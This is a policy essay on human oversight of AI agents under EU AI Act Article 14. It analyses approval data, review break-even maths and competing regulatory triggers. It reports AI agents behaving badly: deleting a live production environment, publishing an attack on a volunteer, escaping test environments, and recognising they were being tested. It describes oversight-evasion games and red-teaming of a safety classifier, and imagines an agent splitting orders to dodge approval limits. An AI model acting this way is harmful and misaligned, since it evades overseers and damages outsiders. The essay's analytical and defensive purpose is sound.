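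### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide unusually good data on human oversight because the software records each approval and interruption. In early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. New users switched to fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

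Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, writing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic also had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping something dangerous is not among the five most common reasons, so the interruption rate is weak evidence that users would catch a harmful action.

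Human supervision was also less common on harder tasks. In a sample of Anthropic's business traffic, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude also made these classifications, without access to any reviews that customers carried out in their own systems.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it put a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks the risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

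People caught only six of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Adding human review would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got past both.

There are good reasons to discount these results somewhat. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to justify making automatic checking the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. The published results also leave out how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands, which is also needed to judge a reviewer. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

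Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Still, users see a plan when they have opinions about how to do the job, whereas the fiftieth request to run a command only delays the finished task. People may be able to exercise judgement over an agent if they are asked at the right moment.

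### Reviewing work that the system does better

If a recruiter is better than the software at ranking applicants, she can see where it went wrong. Once the software is better than she is, it is less obvious what she adds.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

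The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
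| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, each improvement in a system moves some tasks from the first row to the second. The people identifying birds could lower the accuracy of an AI that was right 95% of the time, even though their own skill had not changed. Showing them the AI's explanations or confidence would probably not prevent this, since neither made a significant difference across the experiments.

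Later work mostly agrees. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its 2022 and 2023 studies alone, which hinted that the problem might be fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents keep up to date, covers more recent studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the meta-analysis. It again found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

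These studies are only a partial guide to oversight. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a clerk might with a credit score. But the results varied widely, and the experiments generally measured average performance, so a reviewer who slightly lowered the average but prevented one disaster would score badly. Where the law requires a person to decide, using the AI alone is not an option, and the fairer comparison is between a person with AI and a person working unaided. The person with AI easily outperformed the unaided person.

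### Rare errors and the break-even point

Even a reviewer who never gets worse becomes less useful as errors become rarer. Let *e* again be the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results she corrects, and *f* the share of right results she wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which rearranges to:

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

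Suppose an overseer corrects 60% of a system's wrong results and overturns 2% of its right ones. Her review breaks even when the system is wrong in about 3.2% of cases (0.02 / 0.62). If the system is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, she adds more errors than she removes. In 100,000 results, she corrects 300 of the 500 errors and introduces 1,990 new ones.

That treats every mistake as equally bad. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a wrong reversal, the condition becomes *e* > *f* / (*k* × *d* + *f*). With *k* at 100, the break-even point falls to 0.02 / 60.02, or about 0.03%. The table uses the same reviewer and counts a wrong reversal as one unit of harm and a missed error as 100.

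| Error rate | Errors in 100,000 results | Corrected | Right results overturned | Errors after review | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 | 3,900 | 500,000 | 201,900 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 300 | 1,990 | 2,190 | 50,000 | 21,990 |
| 0.02% | 20 | 12 | 2,000 | 2,008 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

At an error rate of 0.5%, review becomes worthwhile once a missed error does about seven times as much harm as a wrong reversal. The ratio between these harms depends on the job. If a user refuses a coding agent's harmless command, she loses a minute. If she approves the deletion of a customer database, the company may lose months of work, so 100 is a conservative estimate of the ratio. For the applicant ranking, the ratio may be close to one, because either mistake can deprive a good applicant of an interview. The case for individual review of a very accurate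 ranking is therefore much weaker than the case for reviewing an accurate agent that can do serious damage.

The calculation leaves out the reviewer's time. At a minute per result, checking 100,000 results takes about 1,670 hours. If the error rate is 0.5%, she spends five and a half hours for each error she corrects, and if it is 0.02%, she spends nearly 140 hours.

It also assumes that she corrects the same share of errors however rarely they occur. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, and they did worse the more prompts they had already answered. That experiment varied session length, not the error rate, but a reviewer who almost never finds anything wrong seems likely to stop looking carefully. If her catch rate drops to 15% while she still overturns 2% of right results, the break-even point rises to about 12%, or 0.13% if a missed error does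 100 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned result. If both rates fall in proportion, the break-even point doesn't change, but her review does less good above it and less harm below it.

### Article 14 and actions that nobody can take back

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) presuppose a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. People would have to be able to follow the relevant behaviour in real time, and halting or reversing the agent's actions would have to be technically feasible. They consider it naive to assume either for agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several agents interact.

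They also doubt that the usual emergency measures are adequate. A switch that shuts an agent down when certain events occur works only if someone has specified those events in advance. When a newspaper let an Anthropic agent run its office vending machine, the agent gave away a games console and ordered live fish, a purchase few people would have thought to prohibit. Rolling an agent back to an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist. If a recruitment agent emails an applicant's health records to the wrong person, stopping the agent afterwards does not undo the disclosure.

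Gardhouse and colleagues add that the company selling an agent often builds it on another company's model. The seller may not know enough about that model to help an overseer interpret the agent's output or detect its failures.

The argument is more convincing about following the agent's behaviour than about reversing it. Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. If the provider's system holds each rejection until a recruiter approves it, she can override a rejection and may never need to reverse one. Article 14(4)(e) covers halting the system in a safe state, but not undoing what it has already done.

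Irreversible actions also seem to be uncommon so far. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the 998,481 agent actions in its sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is few enough to single out for special treatment. The share would probably be higher among agents that deal mainly with people, because nearly half the sample came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work.

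Following the behaviour is harder because the harm may only appear across many actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a scheduling conflict. Over a week, though, it mostly turns down students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader could have approved each refusal without noticing anything wrong.

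### Rules fixed before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues respond by moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. The group leader would write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what to consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she would compare what it did with those instructions and revise them. For example, she might require it to consult her before declining a second student in one week. An officer who confines a loitering munition to one area for one hour exercises similar control.

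They argue that this is compatible with Article 14(4). Records that a person can inspect help her monitor the system, and triggers that return control to her help her override and stop it. The rules determine when intervention happens during the work, so they do not replace it.

This seems the best reply to the claim that Article 14 cannot work for agents, but a leader with no time to approve the agent's messages may have no time to read its records either. Baum and colleagues concede that companies could document rules and hold regular inspections without changing anything. They also think today's agents do not meet the technical conditions, such as reliably acting on the reasons a person has written down. They say companies should defer deployment where these conditions are not met, but leave open whether deploying anyway would breach Article 14.

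The other difficulty is deciding who has to write the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers must appoint a competent overseer but need not implement the provider's oversight measures. Baum and colleagues point to the deployer's duty under Article 26 to take appropriate measures to use the system as instructed, which could include writing such rules. Their reading seems better, but only where the provider's instructions call for such rules.

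Inspection also depends on what the records contain. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that an ordinary log can show when an action took place without showing whether anyone could have stopped it. To show that, the log must also record who had the authority to intervene and how long they had to do so.

### Asking a person only at consequential steps

A company could also keep human approval but use it sparingly. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) consider human approval valuable but inadequate on its own. Many agents generate more requests than people can meaningfully review. An agent may also break a rule before it reaches the point where it asks for approval. And someone can manipulate an agent into reaching that point through steps that each look harmless. For example, reading a customer database and sending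 an email are both normal, but an email sent just after reading the database may leak customer data.

Kaptein and colleagues want software outside the agent to evaluate each proposed step in light of everything the agent has already done, and to call in a person only when a policy requires it. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average gain in those experiments was not statistically significant.

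Reviewing only irreversible actions could save a lot of labour. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and 0.8% of them are irreversible. Spending ten seconds on every action would take nearly 28 hours, while spending three minutes on each of the 80 irreversible ones would take four. But Anthropic's testers caught hardly anything after 50 requests, so the company using the agent would have to space out the 80 requests, share them between people or present them differently from routine prompts.

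It also matters who decides which steps are consequential. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a European Commission forum in spring 2026, Henri Sirkkavaara compared scoring an agent's actions to the way banks score every transaction for fraud and send a small fraction to staff. He was promoting his own open-source tool for this. Remy Wehrung replied that the more basic question about an agent that can read, export and delete data is why anyone gave it all three permissions. Wehrung's question should come first, because removing a permission the agent does not need eliminates a whole class of approvals without relying on anyone's attention. The remaining permissions still require scoring.

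### AI systems that help with the review

If people cannot keep up with an agent, other AI systems might help them. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker but trusted overseers, human or machine, supervise stronger systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect overseers. Each scores the agent's proposed action and a baseline action, and the penalty on the proposed action grows with the total difference between these scores across overseers.

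In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the capability gap between overseer and system widens. They had AI models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from evading oversight. In one game, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the code. The researchers rated the models using Elo, a chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

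"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that oversight would succeed 10% of the time in the code game at a gap of 400 points in general ability. This assumes a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next stronger one, with the number of links chosen to give the best odds. The highest estimated success rate at that gap was 51.7%, for a debate between two models before a weaker judge, which is hardly better than the 50% expected from picking a side at random.

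The 10% figure rests on several assumptions:

- Skill keeps following the fitted lines, with no levelling off.
- Each link in the chain succeeds or fails independently of the others.
- A model told to behave deceptively is a fair stand-in for one that does so by itself.

The hidden faults were also simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so the figure does not estimate how often a human overseer would fail. Stronger models in the code game were better at producing faults that worked, but it is mildly encouraging that their working faults were no more likely to deceive the Guard than those of weaker models.

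Unlike an AI overseer, a human overseer does not improve with each model release. By the Elo formula, an overseer evenly matched with a system wins half the time. If the system gains 200 points at the task and she gains none, she wins 24% of the time; if it gains 400, she wins 9%. These figures only illustrate the formula, and they assume an opponent that is trying to beat her. Recruitment software normally isn't trying to deceive its overseer, so its errors may be easier to find than deliberate deception. An AI assistant that improves alongside the system could narrow the gap, if she can trust it.

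Anthropic's classifier is an example of AI-assisted review, and it needs outside testing as much as the agent does. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with inputs designed to evade it. Anthropic strengthened it in response, reducing its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

A classifier would not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee the system. It could help a person do so if she understands what it blocks, sees what it has flagged and can overrule it. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, which is the sort of trigger Baum and colleagues have in mind. But users who have seen only a handful of prompts all week may approve them as readily as the testers did.

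### When a more reliable system warrants less review

Some of this effort to preserve review is arguably misplaced. If a system makes few errors, and reviewers catch few of them and spoil some of its correct work, cutting back on review improves the results. Anthropic reports that, from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correcting.

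Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is limited because the flagged sessions were not a random sample and the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work. Still, it counts against the assumption that asking a person is always the cautious option.

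Article 14 can accommodate much of this because its sliding scale takes risk into account. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That view suits a company selling autonomous agents, but it also fairly describes abilities (d) and (e). The argument is weaker for Article 22 of the GDPR, which also protects an applicant's chance to be heard.

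When its tools improve, a company could cut review by more than the improvement justifies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about automating AI research, distinguishes between how much oversight a process needs, how much an organisation has the capacity to provide, and how much it achieves. Better tools add capacity, but an organisation may use the gain to cut costs instead.

A company can justify less review only if it knows the system's error rate, and it has to check results to learn that. To be 95% confident that a system errs in fewer than 3.2% of cases, the company needs to check about 90 randomly chosen results and find no errors. For the 0.03% threshold, which applied when a missed error costs 100 times as much, it needs to check about 9,000. If its checkers notice only 60% of errors, the number rises to about 15,000. A new version of the model may fail in different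 ways, so the company would have to repeat much of this work after each upgrade.

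## Should oversight duties follow use, capability or autonomy

Article 14 does not cover the parcel company's packaging agent, however much it does alone, because negotiating with suppliers is not a listed use. Critics of the AI Act think the law starts in the wrong place. Their case has four steps:

1. A general-purpose system's hazards come from what it can do, across all its uses.
2. Providers can leave the purpose open or exclude the high-risk uses, so the stated purpose is a poor guide to those hazards.
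3. Agents do consequential work that is not among the listed uses.
4. Oversight duties should therefore rise with capability.

The first three steps concern what a use-based law misses. Even if they are right, they do not establish the fourth by themselves, because a duty tied to capability may miss just as much.

### Whether the hazard lies in the model or in its use

The model behind a parcel company's office assistant may also be able to find weaknesses in computer networks, even if the law classes it as office software. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and models deceiving their developers among the possible risks of the most advanced systems. They add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, before the model is put to any use that a law could regulate.

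Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known reply in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. In one of their examples, phishing, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, because the email does not contain that information. They would put the main defences downstream, such as in email filters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they made a similar case about more advanced systems, which they expect people to control by restricting access, monitoring and building in fail-safes.

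California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate domestic applications, but finds that compliance with rules on developing frontier AI is difficult to verify worldwide.

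On human oversight, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. An overseer needs a particular situation to oversee, such as a shortlist or a pending order. Oversight also does nothing against deliberate misuse, since a criminal can supervise his phishing agent closely and still use it to defraud people. The remedy for misuse is safeguards in the model and defences around the victims. The first step therefore supports an oversight duty mainly where a system goes wrong without anyone intending it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is weaker when an agent goes wrong in this way inside the developer's own laboratory, because nobody downstream has yet had a chance to put defences in place.

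### Whether providers can word their way out

A provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses can keep a very capable assistant out of the high-risk class. Providers that aren't trying to avoid that class may still struggle to classify their products. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. Agents raise new classification questions. An agent that trains staff on the job might count as providing vocational training, and one that analyses leases might come close to evaluating evidence for a judge once a dispute reaches court.

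Defenders of the Act can answer that the duty passes to whoever puts the system to a high-risk use. This makes some sense, since the parcel company knows it is screening applicants and the seller may not. But the company can't redesign the product, and a seller that has clearly ruled out such uses doesn't have to help.

Legislators could fix this while keeping use as the trigger. Nannini and colleagues advise operators of general-purpose platforms either to restrict the intended purpose both by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee. The law could require both kinds of restriction, so that a seller would be exempt from the duty to help only if its assistant also refused to score a folder of CVs. Such a filter would sometimes block harmless work, such as a careers teacher sorting practice CVs. It would also be hard to enforce for models that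 customers download and run themselves.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies that make an agent's tools, such as a connector to a payment system, are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act leaves their role mostly to contracts. A purpose-based law could cover these companies, but it would need another category of responsible party.

### Consequential work that is not on the list

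*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that Annex III does not list agents as a category, which leaves most deployed agents outside Article 14. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes two incidents that show what such agents can do. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage in the company's cloud service. In February 2026, another agent wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Amazon blames the outage on a user's misconfigured access permissions rather than on the AI. That is a fair account of the cause, but deciding what an agent may access is a large part of overseeing it.

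Nannini and colleagues show how unevenly the law treats agents with much the same architecture. An agent that screens CVs is subject to all the high-risk requirements. A coding agent is mainly subject to transparency duties, but if its code goes into products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on product security, that Act's duties apply too. An agent that restarts and patches servers can be high-risk if the servers belong to critical infrastructure. Two agents that can each delete a server may therefore be subject to very different obligations.

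The objection is that other laws fill the gap. The model's maker must assess large-scale risks, data protection law applies to nearly every agent that handles names or emails, and the EU has revised its rules on product liability. The volunteer might sue for defamation if he can find out who ran the agent. The risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to supervise their agents even where no statute requires it.

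This works well when the losses fall on the company itself. If the packaging agent orders two years' supply of boxes, the parcel company pays for them and presumably watches the agent more closely afterwards. It works less well when the losses fall on outsiders. An outage that costs 50,000 people €4 each does €200,000 of damage, but hardly anyone sues over €4. The third step is therefore right only for work in which an agent outside the listed uses can seriously harm people who have no practical way to make its operator pay.

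### Capability is hard to measure

Supporters of capability thresholds usually start with computing power. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend it as a first filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), computing power looked promising when developers improved models mainly by training them on more data with more chips, because regulators could track the chips and energy used and roughly predict what the next model could do.

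Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the link between training compute and capability is weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training compute threshold. Such models also do better when they have more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count.

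Training computation is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations for the main training run, 1 × 10^24 for later refinement, and 1 × 10^24 to generate artificial training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, but without the artificial data it is 9.5 × 10^24, just below. A recital in the AI Act includes the computation used to generate such data. An American state with the same threshold could exclude it, and the model would then be covered in the EU but not in that state. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs and models that keep learning after release. They also expect companies to keep models just under any threshold.

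Regulators could test capabilities directly, and the EU can already use such evidence to designate a model below the threshold. But testing takes expert staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 employees across all its tasks in late 2025, while METR alone employs 30 people to evaluate mostly the risks of agents. They also cite research in which models often recognised that they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. Developers also cannot plan if officials act on capability without published rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

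Even a perfect measure of capability would be a poor guide to how closely a person should check a system's work. Reviewers add least where a system outperforms them, so a law that required more approvals at each capability level would demand the most review where it corrects the fewest errors. High capability is a good reason to test a model, secure it and report what goes wrong. Heim and Koessler themselves say that computing power should not determine which safeguards a developer adopts. The fourth step is the weakest part of the critics' case.

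### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to companies, for example once a developer's yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change faster than product rules can. A company-wide duty can also cover activities not tied to any particular model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for insider sabotage. It would still apply if next year's model needed less training computation.

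They do not propose this to replace every other rule, and they leave aside narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims. They object to use-based law partly because of its cost. If every customer must meet heavy requirements before using AI for hiring, some won't buy it, so the burden reaches the developer anyway.

Gardhouse and colleagues see the opposite weakness in the California and New York laws, which depend partly on the developer's size even though a small company can build or run a highly capable agent. The content of the duties is also a problem. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing US law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and that each of the three leading developers has backed away from or worked around its own commitments.

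A tougher version is under consideration inside the US executive branch, according to Lawfare. A self-regulatory organisation would set rules for all frontier developers. The rules would have the force of law and could be appealed, first to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Such a body could hire specialists more easily than a ministry can, but the industry might capture it. Because its rules would apply only to frontier developers, the parcel company would have no new obligations.

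### Autonomy as a setting

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The table applies them to the packaging agent.

| Level | User's role | What the packaging agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps the buyer when she asks, while she runs the negotiation |
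| 2 | Collaborator | Handles some suppliers while she handles others, and she can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the negotiation and asks for her preferences, such as price over speed |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts her only when it is stuck or needs her approval, for instance for a large order |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while she can read the log and switch it off |

They propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue after testing an agent. A certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels for companies that build their own agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. It cites the levels of driving automation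 as proof that regulators can base rules on levels of this kind.

Autonomy is a better basis for oversight duties with cars than with AI agents, because any car can kill someone but some agents can do little harm. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that does calculations all day without supervision, and whose only tool is a calculator. It has a lot of autonomy but very little "agency", their word for the capacity to act, which depends on its tools. A law based only on autonomy would require supervision of this agent, but might not require it for one that can empty a bank account after one careless click. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if a user can release it with a simple approval.

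Their method for measuring autonomy would also need adapting before a regulator could use it. Testers first run the agent without help. If it succeeds at the required rate, it is level 5. If it fails, they increase user involvement until it passes. This measures how much help an agent needs to do well. A bad agent that a company runs unattended would get a low level because it needs a lot of help, even though nobody is helping it. For legal purposes, the involvement that the deployer provides matters more.

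Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, would focus oversight on the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. It splits up a job, assigns the parts, passes information between the agents and can pause for human approval before a risky step. This is a sensible place for a duty because, in the parcel company's three-agent hiring system, a recruiter at that point could see that the extraction agent had lost half a CV before the ranking agent used it. The proposal helps less when the packaging agent negotiates with a supplier's own agent, because each company coordinates only its own side. Nugteren notes in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila that common protocols increasingly let agents from different providers work together.

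### Four cases

From 2016, Australia's government used a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, would average A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would therefore count A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and she would have to prove that wrong.

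The method's arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet. The government dropped the method in November 2019, the same month it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later agreed to refund about A$720 million. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

The table compares this scheme with three more modern systems.

| Case | Listed use | Capability of the model | Size of the developer | Autonomy and stakes together |
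|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Purpose is listed, but the software is probably not AI under the Act | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if the rule covers simple software |
| Applicant ranker on a frontier model | Catches it | Catches the model, not the hiring | Catches the model's maker, not the employer | Catches it because of the stakes |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Usually misses it | Catches only an advanced model beneath it | Catches only a large developer | Catches it |
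| Laboratory's internal agents under test | Misses them | Catches the model if it is advanced enough | Catches them | Catches them, if duties start before release |

Robodebt is a difficult case for anyone who wants to regulate AI as such. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use, but the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Under a recital, this inference must go beyond basic data processing, and Robodebt's income averaging did not. Article 22 of the GDPR does not require inference, so it would have been the more useful European law for a debt notice that no official had properly considered.

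Use is clearly the best trigger for the applicant ranker. The ranker has little autonomy because a recruiter makes the final choice, and testing whether the underlying model can help with cyberattacks does not protect an applicant ranked 412th. Only the listed use creates a duty to let someone examine and correct the ranking.

Coding agents are the best argument for tying oversight duties to autonomy. Writing software sounds harmless, and the danger comes from a permission that the user can grant in a minute. If an agent can only propose changes, a colleague can review them before they take effect, but once it can delete a live environment, the same mistake may take thousands of customers offline.

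It is unclear whether any oversight duty applies in the laboratory, before a system is released. In 2026, agents that developers were running internally escaped their test environments and reached outside systems, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls loss-of-control risks "very much real". Article 14 would not have applied to the escaped agents, because it does not cover research before release and they had no high-risk purpose. The Act's rules on real-world testing seem to be about trials that a developer plans, so they probably would not cover an accidental escape, although one could argue that an agent that reaches a real company's servers is no longer in a laboratory test.

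The duties on the most advanced models fit better, since they cover loss of control and apply even to internal use. But they do not require someone to watch a test as it runs, with the power to cut its network access. A duty on the developer could require this. Of the four triggers, the developer's size suits this case best, because the laboratory builds the agent, runs it and knows what it is connected to.

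### Standards written for agents

Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for harmonised standards that explicitly cover agents. The standards would have to explain how to meet Article 14 when an agent acts by itself, how to manage the personal data it collects continuously, and what accuracy means for tasks with no single right answer. They also want the AI Office to give the makers of advanced models guidance on controlling agents and on risks that arise only when several agents interact.

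This reform is the easiest politically because it needs no new legislation. Its main drawback is that adding questions researchers haven't answered would further delay standards that are already late. Nannini and colleagues mention more than 400 requests for reconsideration on the risk-management draft alone.

Better standards would help a company that sells a recruitment agent. They would do little about Kiro, because harmonised standards for high-risk systems do not bring other systems under Article 14. The guidance for model makers could apply more widely, including in the laboratory, but it would not by itself give the parcel company a way to stop its packaging agent.

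### Adding uses to Annex III

Annex III already covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, so the Commission could probably, without new legislation, add agents that can change or delete such infrastructure. A major outage caused by such an agent would be useful evidence that these agents are risky enough to add.

Such an entry would trigger all the high-risk requirements. A start-up whose coding agent occasionally restarts a server might reasonably remove that function rather than comply. The Commission could limit the burden by naming only large or essential infrastructure, but the entry would then not cover many harmful deletions.

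Listing "AI agents" as a category would be worse. It would cover an agent that books meeting rooms as well as one that can delete a database, and companies would keep arguing about what an agent is. Adding uses one by one is more precise but slower, since legislators tend to discover omitted uses when something goes wrong. It also does not cover the laboratory before release.

### Duties set by autonomy and stakes together

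The most ambitious proposals would set duties according to what a system may do without human involvement and how much harm that could cause. Nannini and colleagues come close to this in their compliance advice. They suggest classifying each action an agent proposes by its domain, business process and type of decision, then using live information, such as the model's confidence, to choose the form of human oversight, so an action that usually goes through might sometimes have to wait for a person.

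Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to their operational risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. For the packaging agent, one version might work like this:

- Orders below €5,000 go through automatically.
- Larger orders wait for the buyer.
- Only she can sign a contract lasting more than a year.

In a hypothetical case where an agent places 40 orders a week and three exceed the limit for human approval, the person overseeing it has only three to consider properly. Kaptein and colleagues say that requiring a person to approve everything would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

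Thresholds are easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that learns that small orders go through faster might split a €60,000 purchase into 13 orders of about €4,600. The rule therefore also needs a limit on the total, and someone has to notice when the agent finds another way around it. Certificates would add to the cost. A company that gives its agent a new tool every month would need 12 renewals a year, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor changes. Without certificates, companies would assess themselves and have an incentive to call most of their agents' actions low-stakes.

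A combined rule must also require oversight whenever stakes are high, even if autonomy is low. If the duty applied only when both were high, it would exclude the applicant ranker, because a recruiter officially decides. That would recreate Article 22's incentive to add a person who confirms whatever the software suggests.

The best approach is probably to combine several triggers, though a single one would be more elegant. The list of uses should stay for decisions about people, where the setting determines what an overseer has to know. Large developers should be specifically required to supervise their internal agents and be able to stop them. Anyone who gives an agent the power to do serious or irreversible harm to outsiders should have to limit its permissions, keep a log and name a person who can stop it, whatever the agent is for. That last duty should be much lighter than the full high-risk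 requirements, or small firms will ignore it.

The package would still be costly to enforce. National authorities would have to inspect settings that change weekly, and Germany's draft law proposed only 100 full-time posts for its national body, which has many other tasks. "Serious" harm would need examples, and companies would dispute them. The package would not cover deliberate misuse, which is a matter for model safeguards and criminal law. It would not cover a scheme like Robodebt either, unless legislators extended it to ordinary software. Even then, it might not have prevented Robodebt, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging did not fit the legislation, and officials went ahead anyway.
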